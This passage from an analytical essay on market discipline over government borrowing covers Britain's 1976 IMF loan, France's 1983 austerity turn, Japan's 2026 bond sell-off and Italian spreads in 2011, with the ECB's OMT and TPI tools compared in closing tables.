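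Crosland then gave way without changing his economic views. History of Government's *A private public record office* (2014) compares the official minutes of the next day's meeting with Benn's diary. When Callaghan backed Healey, Crosland called this "a completely new factor" and said he would support them both. The minutes record a worry that it would be very serious for the party and the country if people learned that the cabinet had overruled both men. Tom McNally, Callaghan's political secretary, told the Strand Group seminar that Callaghan had appealed to Crosland for the sake of party unity and the government's survival.

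The cabinet agreed to cut spending by £1 billion in 1977-78, less than 1% of GDP, and by £1.5 billion the year after. On 15 December, Healey signed the letter committing Britain to the package. The next day he told the Commons that the American, German and Japanese governments were satisfied (Hansard, 1976).

The terms were milder than some of the lenders' demands. Bernard Donoughue, head of Callaghan's policy unit, recalled that a US Treasury official, Ed Yeo, had at first asked for £5 billion of cuts. Rogers reports that when the IMF's managing director, Johannes Witteveen, demanded a £3 billion cut for the second year, Healey told him to "take a running jump". They settled on a smaller cut that might grow if the economy did well.

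### Forecasts that were too high

The Treasury had predicted that the British government would need to borrow £10.5 billion in 1976-77, but the actual figure was £8.5 billion, according to Economics Help's *UK – IMF Crisis of 1976*. Borrowing was therefore slightly below the £8.7 billion the cabinet had accepted for the following year, even before the new cuts took effect. Britain did not draw the whole loan and soon repaid what it had drawn.

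Healey later said the episode had been unnecessary, and there were already grounds for doubt in 1976. The IMF's own forecast was nearly £1 billion below the Treasury's, and Donoughue's unit had warned Callaghan against basing major decisions on such unreliable figures. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's copy of a Commons debate shows that Healey told MPs the National Institute, an independent research body, expected much lower borrowing than others did.

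Large errors were likely because borrowing is the difference between spending and revenue, which are both much larger. Public spending was around half of GDP, or roughly £65 billion, so overestimating it by 3% was enough to put the borrowing forecast £2 billion too high. Donoughue, quoted in the magazine Lobster, recorded a suspicion that the Treasury had inflated the forecast to "bounce" ministers into cuts. The size of the error does not show this, since an honest forecaster could easily have made the same error.

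A better forecast might not have spared the government the cuts. Several participants in the Strand Group seminar thought that investors wanted visible proof of the government's resolve, however much it was borrowing. A former Treasury official remembered a colleague's joke that only burning down a couple of hospitals would satisfy them. But newspapers reported the forecasts, which contributed to investors' distrust, so the Treasury's forecasting error probably added to the pressure on the government.

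Britain's shortage of foreign money was more real, though it looked temporary. Howard calculated that Britain might need $5.7 billion in 1977 to keep the pound roughly where it was. He expected Britain to pay $2.5 billion more abroad than it received, and thought foreigners might withdraw up to $3.2 billion from the sterling balances. After repaying the G10 credit, Britain would have only about $3.2 billion of reserves. It could try to borrow more from foreign banks, but they might refuse if the IMF did. Howard expected North Sea oil to bring Britain's foreign payments close to balance by 1978.

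These figures give some support to Crosland's view that Britain needed money to cover a difficult period more than it needed cuts. But they don't show that anyone would have lent the money on those terms. Sir Douglas Wass, the Treasury's most senior official, warned that if the talks failed, the government would need even harsher measures to stop a run on the pound. Wass wanted an agreement, so he had a reason to stress the risks of failure.

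### Had Labour already changed course?

Labour had started moving away from Keynesian policy before it applied to the IMF. The political scientist Steve Ludlam, whose work Rogers discusses, concludes that the IMF agreement confirmed a change already well under way. He points to spending cuts in the April 1975 budget and in the plans published in February 1976, and argues that Labour had in practice stopped treating full employment as its main aim by its first, mildly deflationary budget. In April 1976 the government also began enforcing cash limits, so departments no longer automatically received more money when prices rose. In July it announced £1 billion of cuts for the following year and a rise in employers' social security contributions.

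Rogers goes further and argues that the Treasury used the crisis to get cuts it already wanted. In December 1974 Wass had recommended higher taxes and lower spending, but accepted that the chancellor might find this politically impossible "without the external crisis which would justify it". In October 1976 the Governor of the Bank of England wanted the government to announce cuts before the negotiations. Most of Healey's advisers thought he should wait, and he agreed, partly because everyone expected the lenders to demand cuts, which ministers could then present as a condition of the loan.

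This is good evidence that Healey used the IMF as cover, but it doesn't show that the pressure was imaginary. Wass argued in his 1974 paper that the deficit would be unsustainable because of its effect on confidence, so officials wanted cuts partly because they expected creditors to lose confidence. Whether the government was coerced also depends on whose wishes count as the government's. Mark Harmon, a scholar whom Rogers criticises, starts from the promises in Labour's manifestos and concludes that outsiders coerced the government. Rogers starts from the Treasury's papers and finds that it got much of what it wanted. Both can be right, because most of the cabinet opposed the cuts until Callaghan intervened.

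Britain in 1976 only partly meets the five conditions for market discipline. In February the government had planned to increase spending in real terms in each of the next four years, and it replaced those plans under pressure. But the Treasury had encouraged the pound's initial fall, so investors' dislike of the spending plans cannot explain the whole fall. The cost of doing nothing was large, though how much of it Britain could have absorbed depended on how far ministers would let the pound drop. Without the pressure, Healey would probably still have made some cuts, but the rest of the cabinet would probably have accepted fewer of them, and later. The IMF set the final terms, but Britain needed the loan because others had drained its reserves.

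### France: expansion and three devaluations

France had less freedom than Britain over its exchange rate. It belonged to the European Monetary System (EMS), in which most members agreed to keep their currencies within 2.25% of fixed rates against one another. Central banks had to intervene when a currency reached its limit. Members could change the rates only by agreement, so France had to negotiate any devaluation with West Germany and the other members.

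The Socialist François Mitterrand won the presidential election on 10 May 1981, and money began to leave France the next day as investors reacted to what they expected him to do. Mitterrand had not yet taken office and the outgoing government was only a caretaker, so the Bank of France had to act alone. It spent $5 billion, a third of its reserves, and raised its discount rate to a record 18%, according to CVCE (2013), a research centre on European integration.

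According to Citéco, the economics museum in Paris, the new government raised welfare benefits, shortened the working week to 39 hours, lowered the retirement age to 60, introduced a wealth tax and nationalised banks and large industrial firms. The programme was bold, but it raised demand fairly little. Fulla (2023), in *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was*, puts its cost at 1% of GDP, half that of the stimulus a right-wing government introduced in 1975.

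A modest expansion could still drain the reserves because other countries were not expanding. In 1982 the French economy grew by 2.5% while West Germany's shrank by 0.4%. French households bought more imports, but Germans did not buy correspondingly more from France. French prices were also rising faster than German ones. If prices rise in a year by 12% in France and 5% in Germany while the exchange rate stays fixed, French goods become almost 7% more expensive relative to German ones, and French exporters start to lose customers. Investors could see that the government would eventually have to devalue.

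France devalued three times, and the mark rose on each occasion. The changes made a mark 30% dearer in francs within eighteen months.

| Date | Change in the franc | Change in the mark | Rise in the franc price of a mark | French domestic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | −3% | +5.5% | 8.8% | Freeze on 15 billion francs of spending |
| June 1982 | −5.75% | +4.25% | 10.6% | Wage and price freeze, limit on the public deficit |
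| March 1983 | −2.5% | +5.5% | 8.2% | Plan to reduce demand by 65 billion francs |

Early critics thought Mitterrand should have devalued heavily as soon as he took office. Eloire (2020), in *France’s 1983 “turn toward austerity” as a regulatory process*, traces this argument to studies from the late 1980s onwards. A single large devaluation would have removed the reason to speculate on another, and Mitterrand could have blamed it on his predecessor. But it would have raised import prices at once, and France's partners would still have had to agree to it.

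### The choice of March 1983

After local elections in March 1983, Mitterrand had to choose between keeping the franc in the EMS and letting it float. Those who wanted to leave hoped to lower interest rates and protect French industry from imports while it recovered. They included the industry minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, the social affairs minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, and the businessman Jean Riboud. The finance minister, Jacques Delors, and the prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, wanted to stay. Mauroy later explained, in an interview held by the Archives de Lille, that a floating franc might have fallen very sharply, especially against the dollar. France paid for many of its imports in dollars, so a fall would have raised inflation.

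The shortage of reserves was an argument for staying in the system, even though membership obliged France to use them. Leaving would have removed the need for reserves only if France had let the franc float freely. France had dollar debts as well as dollar imports, so any government would probably have tried to slow the franc's fall. With little foreign money to spend, the Bank of France would have had to rely on very high interest rates, which those who wanted to leave hoped to escape.

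In the usual account of the decision, Michel Camdessus, the director of the Treasury, explained this to Laurent Fabius, the budget minister. Fabius had leaned towards leaving, but he changed sides when he learned how low the reserves were, and this helped persuade Mitterrand. Camdessus described the decision 32 years later in CVCE's *Interview with Michel Camdessus (Paris, 8 October 2015)* (2015). Fulla reports that a popular book by two journalists influenced participants so strongly that some cited it instead of their own recollections. The presidential files are better evidence that the concern was real, because they include notes on the reserves and the foreign debt from January 1983, two months before the decision.

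On 21 March the EMS members agreed to lower the franc by 2.5% and raise the mark by 5.5%. France would have had to devalue by about 7.6% to reach the same rate against the mark on its own, so Germany's revaluation spared Mitterrand much of the embarrassment. In exchange, France promised austerity.

Delors announced ten measures on 25 March, including an extra levy on incomes, a compulsory loan from better-off taxpayers, and a limit of 2,000 francs a year on what tourists could spend abroad. The government meant to reduce demand by 65 billion francs, or between 1.5% and 2% of GDP. That was more than the 1981 expansion had added to it.

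The pressure on the franc soon eased, and minutes of a meeting of European central bank governors that May, kept by the ECB (1983), record a large return of capital. Some of it came back because firms reversed the precautions they had taken before the devaluation, and some because of interest-rate differences, so the inflow doesn't show that investors approved of the austerity plan.

### What forced the French reversal?

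Fulla rejects the claim, made by many writers, that French socialism converted in March 1983 to neoliberalism, meaning the free-market policies then associated with Margaret Thatcher. The government kept the nationalised companies, continued to negotiate with the unions and increased benefits for people who lost their jobs. Its advisers admired West Germany and treated Thatcher's Britain as an example to avoid. Large-scale financial deregulation came later, under Fabius and then under the right. Fulla also denies that policy changed suddenly in 1983, since Delors had frozen spending in October 1981 and the first full austerity plan dated from June 1982.

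Fulla's evidence is strong against the label "neoliberal", but weaker against the external pressures that other historians emphasise. Both earlier steps towards austerity accompanied a devaluation. If the reversal began in late 1981, it began when the franc was also coming under pressure. An early start would count against market discipline as an explanation only if the government had begun to retreat while the franc was not under pressure.

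Warlouzet's *The spectre of the 1983 French financial crisis* uses British, German and European records to argue that the pressure on France peaked in March 1983 and that this was a turning point. According to Warlouzet, ministers feared a financial crisis that would bring in the IMF, but negotiations with Germany largely averted it. Fulla notes that Warlouzet compares the danger with Britain's in 1976. A loan from the European Community also eased France's position. The French government had an obvious reason to prefer a bargain with its neighbours to an IMF programme, but France never applied to the IMF, so nobody knows what conditions it would have faced.

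Fear of a crisis only partly explains why the supporters of leaving lost the argument. In *Analyser la politique économique à partir de facteurs sociaux*, Eloire and Dallery (2023) examined notes and memoranda from the files of four of Mitterrand's advisers. They conclude that external constraint, economic ideas and the advisers' efforts to win over the president all mattered, and that none was enough alone. Eloire's earlier study identified only 34 people who took part in the dispute, which stayed out of the press until a week before the decision. The staffs of Delors, Mauroy and Mitterrand were very active, but Eloire found no participants from the staffs of Chevènement, Bérégovoy or Fabius.

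Chevènement himself said in a 1989 interview quoted by CVCE that his side's weakness had been its failure to offer a sufficiently worked-out alternative. The president therefore had to compare a detailed plan for staying in the European Monetary System with a vague one for leaving it. Presidential advisers' files may exaggerate the advisers' influence, but Chevènement had no reason to flatter his opponents.

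Mitterrand also had motives that had little to do with the reserves. Lionel Jospin, then leader of the Socialist Party, thought Mitterrand wanted to pursue an ambitious European policy and doubted that leaving the EMS would improve France's trade balance. France and West Germany were also cooperating closely on security. In January 1983 Mitterrand had spoken in the German parliament at the height of a dispute over nuclear missiles in Europe, and leaving the EMS two months later would have damaged that cooperation.

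The French case comes closer than the British one to market discipline, if judged over the whole period from May 1981. The government had begun an expansionary programme, and investors sold francs because of the effects they expected, though higher French inflation predated Mitterrand. The Bank of France could not have defended the old exchange rates for long. The government then stopped expanding demand, although it kept many of its social reforms and the nationalised companies. If the franc had been secure, the government would have had little reason to freeze spending within five months of taking office.

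By March 1983, France's shortage of reserves meant that Mitterrand could not keep both the old exchange rate and the old policy, but he could still have taken the franc out of the EMS. He judged that leaving would be worse than austerity, and West Germany made staying easier by revaluing the mark. Leaving might have forced him into austerity anyway, because a steep fall in the franc would have raised prices and the cost of France's dollar debts.

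## Whether issuing its own currency protects a government: Japan and the euro members

Britain in 1976 and France in 1983 ran short of foreign money, which their central banks could not create. A government that owes only its own currency can always make the payments it has promised, because its central bank can buy its bonds with newly created money if investors refuse to. Economists call this monetary sovereignty. It requires a government to borrow in a currency that its own central bank issues, and to let that currency float. Japan, Britain and the United States have monetary sovereignty, but members of the euro area do not, because they share a central bank that no single government controls.

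Having a floating exchange rate matters as much as issuing the currency. Russia defaulted on rouble bonds in August 1998, although its central bank could have created the roubles to repay them. Russia had been trying to hold the rouble's exchange rate, and bondholders paid in new roubles could have exchanged them for the central bank's remaining dollars. A government with a floating currency may still choose to default if it thinks the alternative is very high inflation, but investors cannot force it to.

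Investors can still harm a government that issues its own currency. Suppose the holders of £50 billion of maturing gilts want their money back, nobody else will lend, and the Bank of England creates the money to repay them. The former bondholders now hold that sum in bank deposits. If they spend it when the economy is near full capacity, prices rise. If they exchange it for dollars, the pound falls and imports cost more. In a slump they may leave most of it in the bank, with little effect. Investors who expect inflation also have a reason to sell their bonds before it arrives. If someone buys a bond expecting 2% inflation and inflation is 5% for three years, the repayment buys about 8% less than they expected, even though the government pays in full.

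### Britain and Spain in 2011

The Belgian economist Paul De Grauwe made the best-known case for the claim in a 2011 paper, "The Governance of a Fragile Eurozone". Britain's government debt was about 89% of GDP that year and Spain's about 72%, and De Grauwe thought Britain's debt outlook was worse. Yet in early 2011 Spain paid about two percentage points more than Britain to borrow for ten years.

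De Grauwe's explanation depends on what investors do with their money after they sell a government's bonds. Someone who sells British government bonds (gilts) receives pounds. To take the money abroad, they have to find a buyer for the pounds, so the pounds stay in the British banking system and the exchange rate falls. If the government still can't find lenders, the Bank of England can buy its bonds. Someone who sells Spanish bonds receives euros and can put them straight into German bonds. The money leaves Spanish banks, there is no falling exchange rate to discourage further selling, and the Spanish government cannot make the European Central Bank (ECB) replace the missing lenders. It may then run out of cash and default, even if it could have afforded its debt at a normal interest rate.

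The two countries differed in other ways too. Spain's property boom had collapsed, and the government would probably have to cover some of the savings banks' losses, which the 72% figure left out. British government debt ran for about 14 years on average, roughly twice as long as Spain's, so Britain had much less to refinance each year. The Bank of England had also bought £200 billion of gilts to stimulate the economy. Those purchases are part of De Grauwe's point, since Spain had no central bank that could do the same for it alone. But Spain's bank losses and shorter-term debt would have raised its yields under any currency.

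Comparing more countries helps with this problem. In *Self-Fulfilling Crises in the Eurozone*, De Grauwe and Ji (2012) compare euro members with "stand-alone" countries, which borrow in their own currencies. They found that much of the rise in Portuguese, Irish, Greek and Spanish spreads in 2010-11 was unconnected to the growth in those countries' debts. They attribute it to self-fulfilling fear, which became very strong from the end of 2010.

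They infer fear from whatever the debt figures don't explain, so they may count other news as fear. In October 2010, for example, the French and German leaders agreed that private bondholders should share the losses in future euro-area rescues. An investor who sold Irish bonds after that was responding to a real change in risk. Still, such an announcement would have mattered little for a country whose central bank could buy its bonds. Spain's ten-year yield passed 7% in July 2012, when Britain's was about 1.5%. Spain's yield fell after the ECB promised to buy the bonds of members in difficulty.

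### Modern monetary theory and its critics

Modern monetary theory (MMT) takes the argument further. Stephanie Kelton, its best-known advocate, argues in *The Deficit Myth* (2020) that a government with monetary sovereignty does not need to raise money before it spends. It creates money by spending, and taxes and bond sales withdraw some of it afterwards. On this view, the interest rate on government debt is a policy choice, and the real limit on spending is inflation, which occurs when total demand exceeds what the economy can produce. MMT economists have often cited Japan as evidence.

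Most of their critics agree that nobody can force such a government to default, but disagree about how much freedom this gives it. N. Gregory Mankiw, in "A Skeptic's Guide to Modern Monetary Theory" (2020), points out that newly created money usually ends up as deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank, which pays interest on them. The government has therefore still borrowed, in a different form. If a central bank has bought bonds worth 50% of GDP, each percentage point it adds to its interest rate immediately costs the public sector another 0.5% of GDP a year, whereas with ordinary bonds the cost would rise gradually. If the central bank stopped paying interest on the deposits, banks would lend more freely and inflation would probably rise.

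Another objection is that MMT relies on the legislature to raise taxes or cut spending when inflation picks up, which elected politicians find hard. Central banks raise interest rates partly because they can do it within weeks and without a vote in parliament.

### Why Japan borrowed so cheaply

For about 25 years, Japan seemed to show that a government with its own currency could owe almost any amount. Its debt passed 200% of GDP, yet its ten-year yield rarely exceeded 2% after the late 1990s and sometimes fell below zero. Traders called betting against Japanese bonds "the widowmaker" because foreign hedge funds lost so much money doing it.

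Japanese investors owned almost 90% of the government's debt. Households kept much of their savings in bank deposits, and the banks put the money into government bonds. Insurers and pension funds also bought the bonds, to match the future payments they owed in yen. These investors were free to sell, but foreign bonds would have exposed them to swings in the exchange rate, and domestic alternatives paid little.

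Low inflation made investors content to hold Japanese government bonds. Consumer prices were slightly lower in 2012 than in 1998, so a bond that yielded 1% earned a real return of about 1% a year. Low inflation also allowed the Bank of Japan to buy bonds on an enormous scale. The Bank was trying to raise inflation to its 2% target, which required low interest rates and plenty of new money, and these suited the finance ministry too. The Bank greatly increased its purchases in 2013, and a decade later it owned more than half of the government's bonds.

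In September 2016 the Bank of Japan also began holding the ten-year government bond yield at about zero, a policy called yield curve control. It offered to buy unlimited amounts of bonds at a fixed yield, which capped the market yield because no holder would accept a lower price from anyone else. For several years the cap allowed the Bank to buy fewer bonds, because investors believed the Bank would defend it and did not test it.

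Investors tested the Bank of Japan's cap on bond yields in 2022, when other central banks were raising interest rates quickly. The Bank defended the cap by buying record amounts of bonds, and the yen fell from about 115 to the dollar in early March to 150 in October. The finance ministry spent about 9 trillion yen's worth of its foreign reserves to slow the fall. This largely fits De Grauwe's argument, since the Bank could not fix both the yield and the exchange rate. However, the yen would probably have weakened even if nobody had worried about Japanese debt, because American bonds paid far more. The Bank loosened the cap in stages and abandoned it in March 2024.

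### The sell-off of 2026

Most older accounts of Japan's low yields did not consider what would happen if inflation returned. Inflation did return in 2022, and the Bank of Japan began to withdraw its support for the government bond market. It raised its interest rate several times from 2024 and planned to cut its monthly bond purchases from about 6 trillion yen to about 3 trillion by early 2026. Life insurers had been the main buyers of the longest bonds, but by then they had largely completed the purchases they needed to prepare for new solvency rules.

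Meanwhile, the government was planning to spend more. Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, called an early election in January 2026 and proposed suspending the 8% consumption tax on food for two years. The forty-year yield jumped by about a quarter of a percentage point the next day and passed 4% for the first time. Takaichi won the election easily. AsiaOne's *Japan's government approves Takaichi's costly food tax cut despite fiscal concerns* (2026) reported that the cabinet endorsed the tax cut on 5 August.

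Two weeks later the ten-year yield reached 2.945%, its highest in three decades. *Japan has few answers as bond rout puts fiscal plans at risk* (Kihara, 2026), a Reuters analysis, described investors as worried about both the size of the debt and inflation caused by the war in the Middle East. They had begun to expect the Bank of Japan to raise its rate to 2% instead of stopping near 1.5%. Subsidies were keeping the official core inflation rate below 2%, which made underlying inflation harder to see. The yield rose further, to 3.115% on 25 September, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Long-Term Interest Rate Climbs to 3.115%, Highest in 30 Years*.

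The Japanese government had assumed an interest rate of 3% in its budget and set aside 31 trillion yen for debt service, which includes some repayment of principal. In its baseline, the finance ministry projected that debt service would rise to 41 trillion yen in the 2029 financial year, with the ten-year yield at 3.6%. The increase equals roughly 1.5% of GDP.

Takaichi's spending plans depended on the economy's growth rate exceeding the interest rate on government debt. The debt equation from the British example shows how much this mattered. Japan's debt is about 207% of GDP, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited in Xinhua's *Japan's 10-year gov't bond yield hits highest level since Sept. 1996* (2026). If inflation is 2% and real growth is 1%, GDP in yen grows by about 3% a year. At an average interest rate of 1%, close to what Japan was paying on its existing bonds in the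 mid-2020s, the government could run a primary deficit of 4% of GDP without raising the debt ratio. At 3%, it would have to balance its primary budget to keep the ratio from rising. Japanese bonds run for about nine years on average, so the government has time to make this large adjustment.

On 5 October the thirty-year yield reached a record 4.235%. Takaichi told parliament the same day that she would "control" bond issuance and respond quickly to unexpected market moves (Kihara 2026, *Takaichi pledges fiscal discipline as Japan's debt bill rises*, Reuters). She called fiscal sustainability a prerequisite for her policy. But in the same speech she promised "massive, long-term fiscal expenditure" to attract private investment, and ministries were already asking for record budgets.

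### Discipline or normalisation?

Yields can rise because inflation and the central bank's interest rate have risen, even if investors are no more worried about the government's finances. A lender who expects 2% inflation and wants a real return of 1% will ask for about 3%, which is close to what Japan was paying in September. By that standard, Japan's yields were unusual in the 2010s. Even at its peak, Japan's ten-year yield was about two percentage points below the US yield, which had passed 5.2%. If investors had been setting yields mainly by the size of governments' debts, Japan would have paid more than the United States.

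The timing also suggests that much of the pressure came from abroad. *Japan's 10-year bond yield hits 3-decade high* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in August that Japanese yields were following a worldwide fall in bond prices. *JGB 10-Year Yields Slip Toward 2.6% as 40-Year Yields Lag* (Gehrke, 2026) cites Takayuki Miyajima, an economist at Sony Financial Group, who found that Japanese ten-year yields had largely tracked American ones in November as well.

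Movements in the longest bonds suggest more worry about government finances. The January jump came immediately after a Japanese policy announcement, and Reuters also attributed a sell-off to the lack of any plan to pay for the tax cut. When ten-year yields fell in late November, forty-year yields fell much less. Gehrke reports that investors were worried about how many bonds the government would sell the following year, and that demand at a forty-year auction on 25 November was weaker than at the previous one. Falling share prices had also led some investors to sell bonds to rebalance their portfolios, so worry about government finances was again only part of the reason.

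The tax cut would have little direct effect on Japan's debt, because it would cost about 5 trillion yen a year, or less than 1% of GDP, for two years. Investors may have doubted that it would be temporary, because a future government would have to raise the tax on food from 1% to 8% in a single step. They may also have taken it as a sign of how the government would deal with inflation. Naomi Muguruma, chief bond strategist at Mitsubishi UFJ Morgan Stanley Securities, told Reuters that the central problem was doubt about the government's resolve to fight inflation. A tax cut lowers food prices at first but leaves households with more to spend when prices are already rising. Even under MMT, the remedy for excess demand would be to raise taxes.

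The government made several concessions on wording and financing. *Japan bond jitters overshadow Takaichi's first economic policy roadmap* (Kihara, 2026) reports that from June onwards, rising yields forced the government to revise several times what its economic blueprint said about monetary policy. News On Japan's *Japan to Cut Food Consumption Tax to 1% for Two Years* reports that in September the government ruled out deficit-financing bonds to pay for the tax cut but postponed choosing another source until the end of the year. Fiscal conservatives in Takaichi's own party, as well as investors, were asking for restraint.

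The government kept most of the tax cut. The bill sets a rate of 1% instead of the zero proposed in January, which preserves seven-eighths of the cut and is hardly a reversal, whatever the reason for the change. The tax cut and new cash benefits would together cost about 10 trillion yen over two years from April 2027, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Cabinet approves bill for 1st food consumption tax cut* (2026). The lower house passed the bill on 6 November. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc pushes tax cut bill through lower house amid criticism* (2026) reported that a few ruling party members walked out before the vote, including Takaichi's predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, who said the bill would "undermine fiscal discipline".

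The governing coalition has 120 of the 247 seats in the upper house, four short of a majority, according to *食料品の消費税1％法案が衆院通過 起立多数で可決、与党過半数割れの参院へ* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. An upper house committee was still questioning Takaichi and other ministers about the bill on 7 December, five days before the session was due to end, according to the chamber's website, 参議院 (2026). If the upper house rejects the bill, the lower house can override it by a two-thirds majority, and the coalition holds about three-quarters of the lower house's seats.

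Yields had fallen somewhat by then, although the government had not withdrawn its plan. The ten-year yield was 2.810% on 4 December, according to Yicai's *日本10年期国债收益率上涨3个基点* (2026). The thirty-year yield was 3.995% the day before, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *日本30年期国债收益率上升4.5个基点，至3.995%* (2026). Gehrke mentions easing concern about fiscal expansion among the reasons for the November fall, so Takaichi's promises may have helped, but cheaper oil and lower American yields were also pushing Japanese yields down.

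Japan in 2026 therefore looks mostly like a case of normalisation, with investors demanding some extra yield on the longest bonds for fiscal risk. It does not meet the definition of market discipline, because the government kept its main policy. That could change if paying for the tax cut forces Takaichi to give up other spending she wanted.

### The price of using the central bank

The Bank of Japan could have ended the sell-off at any time by bringing back its cap on yields. It kept emergency purchases available for disorderly markets, but a source familiar with its thinking told Reuters that it saw little need for them while fundamentals were driving the rise in yields. One of its inflation measures, which excludes special factors such as subsidies, was 3.5% in October. Large bond purchases would have added to inflation and probably weakened the yen, which had already lost more than a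 quarter of its dollar value since early 2022. The Bank would therefore have had to choose in 2026 between holding down yields and pursuing its inflation target, whereas in 2016 the same purchases could do both.

A government that borrows in a currency it issues cannot be forced to default merely because investors stop lending to it. But inflation can still reduce the real value of what bondholders receive, so fear of inflation, rather than of open default, can still start the self-fulfilling cycle in Calvo's model. A central bank can break the cycle by refusing to create money for the government, but the government then has to pay the higher interest rate or borrow less.

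Nor does a floating currency help much if ministers are unwilling to let it fall, as in Britain in 1976.

Spain could have made better use of a central bank of its own in 2011 than Japan could in 2026. More than a fifth of Spain's workforce was unemployed, so buying government bonds with new money would have carried much less risk of inflation. A cheaper currency would have helped Spanish exporters, but it would also have made any debts still in euros harder to repay.

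## Yield spreads inside the euro: Italy in 2011 and 2018, France in 2026

Investors compare each euro-area government's bond yields with those of Germany, the safest borrower in the same currency. The spread is the difference between the two countries' yields at the same maturity. ABC Bourse's *L'écart de taux se creuse entre la France et l'Allemagne* (2026) put the French ten-year yield at 4.95% on 16 November 2026 and the German one at 3.40%, a spread of about 155 basis points. Expected inflation and the ECB's interest rate affect both yields in much the same way, so most of the spread reflects what investors think of French bonds in particular.

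### What a spread measures

An investor who buys a French bond instead of a German one takes a larger risk that the government will default. The investor also risks France leaving the euro and repaying in a new currency worth less, which economists call redenomination risk. French bonds are slightly harder to sell in a panic, when many investors prefer German ones.

Suppose investors think a government has a 1% chance of defaulting in the next year, and that they would lose 40% if it did. They need an extra 0.4 percentage points of yield to break even. If they also see a 2% chance that the country leaves the euro and its new currency falls by 25%, they need another 0.5 points. If they want a further 0.1 points because the bonds are harder to sell, the spread is one percentage point. In practice investors usually ask for more than their expected losses, because a default would probably come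 when they were losing money elsewhere too.

A 2.25% chance of default and no risk of exit would produce the same spread, so the spread alone is not enough to tell which one investors fear. The prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against default, give some indication. Under the older industry rules, these contracts did not pay out merely because a G7 country such as Italy or France switched to a new currency, but under the rules introduced in 2014 they generally do. The price difference between the two types is a rough measure of the fear of exit, and for Italy it rose sharply in May 2018. Spending cuts may reduce the fear of default, but a minister can reduce the fear of exit at no cost to the budget by making a credible promise to stay in the euro.

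### How a spread reaches the banks

Banks in the euro area hold many of their own government's bonds, so a wider spread can hurt the economy long before it adds much to the government's interest bill. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets, including €10 billion of its government's bonds, and €6 billion of capital to absorb losses. If yields rise by two percentage points and the bonds lose 10% of their value, the bank loses €1 billion, a sixth of its capital. To restore its ratio of capital to assets without raising new capital, it would have to cut its assets to about €83 billion, mostly by lending less.

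Accounting rules soften this, because a bank that intends to hold bonds until they mature does not have to record the loss. But the bonds are still worth less as collateral when the bank borrows. Its borrowing costs also rise, because investors doubt that a weak government could rescue it. If the bank lends less, the economy slows, tax revenue falls and the government's finances get worse, which gives investors another reason to sell its bonds.

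### Italy in 2011: the letter and the resignation

At the start of 2011, Italy had government debt of about 120% of GDP and an economy that had barely grown for a decade. Its deficit was smaller than those of many other rich countries, and investors had tolerated the debt for years. In July, as EU governments negotiated losses for holders of Greek bonds, investors began to sell Italian bonds. The ten-year spread rose from under two percentage points at the end of June to about four in early August.

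On 5 August 2011 Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the ECB, and Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy, who was due to succeed Trichet, sent a confidential letter to Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. The newspaper Corriere della Sera published it in September. Trichet and Draghi asked for a balanced budget in 2013, a year earlier than the government had planned, mainly through spending cuts. They also asked for stricter pension rules, easier dismissal of workers, more wage bargaining at company level and large-scale privatisation of local services. They wanted the government to act by decree and parliament to approve the decrees by the end of September.

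On the evening of the letter, Friday 5 August, Berlusconi announced that he would balance the budget in 2013. The letter had not mentioned bond purchases, but the ECB began buying Italian bonds the following Monday. The ten-year yield fell from above 6% to about 5% within days.

His resolve weakened when the yield fell. At the end of August the coalition dropped a planned levy on high earners and softened cuts to local government. Yields rose again, and in early September the government restored a smaller levy and added an increase in value-added tax. These few weeks are the best evidence that the pressure changed Italian policy, because the government's commitment to austerity rose and fell with the yield. The ECB was in a difficult position, because its bond purchases relieved the pressure that had made its requests persuasive.

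The resignation is harder to attribute to investors. On 8 November Berlusconi won a routine vote on the public accounts with only 308 votes in a chamber of 630, because several of his own deputies withheld their support. That evening he promised to resign once parliament had passed the budget law. The ten-year yield was already above 6.5%, but it did not pass 7% until the next day, so crossing that famous threshold cannot have caused the promise. Investors feared that he would delay, and a large clearing house, which guarantees trades between banks, had just demanded bigger deposits from anyone trading Italian bonds. Parliament hurried the law through, and Berlusconi resigned on 12 November.

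President Giorgio Napolitano asked Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, to form a government without party politicians. Monti later confirmed that Napolitano had sounded him out that summer, well before the yield peaked. Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, wrote in his memoir *Stress Test* (2014) that European officials had asked the Americans to help force Berlusconi out by refusing to support IMF loans to Italy while he stayed in office, and that the Americans declined. But it was Italian deputies who ended Berlusconi's majority, and the lower house approved Monti's government by 556 votes to 61.

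Without the sell-off, the ECB would probably not have sent its letter, and Berlusconi might have stayed in office a while longer. But he had been weak for a year, and had won a confidence vote in December 2010 by only three votes. The ECB chose most of the policies he was under pressure to adopt. The European Commission played a smaller part. It sent officials to Rome in November 2011 to check on reforms Berlusconi had promised other EU leaders. His coalition partner, the Northern League, had blocked the pension changes that Monti's government passed in December 2011.

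Monti adopted most of the policies investors were thought to want, but this did not bring lasting relief from high yields. Yields fell in early 2012, after the ECB lent banks across the euro area about €1 trillion for three years. Italian banks used some of the money to buy their government's bonds, which tied their finances more closely to the government's. By late July the ten-year yield was above 6.5% again.

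### The ECB's two purchase tools

Draghi, by then the ECB's president, said on 26 July 2012 that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), a promise to buy a troubled government's bonds if it accepted conditions. Ten years later, after rising interest rates had widened Italian spreads again, the bank added the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI). It set no limit in advance on purchases under either tool.

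| | OMT (2012) | TPI (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To counter unfounded fears that the euro will break up | To counter unwarranted, disorderly rises in yields that disrupt monetary policy |
| Bonds eligible | Mainly one to three years from repayment | One to ten years from repayment |
| What a government must do | Agree a programme with the euro area's rescue fund and keep to it | Comply with EU budget rules, have sustainable debt, avoid severe economic imbalances and keep its reform commitments |
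| Who judges | The lenders behind the programme, then the ECB | The ECB, drawing partly on assessments by the Commission and others |

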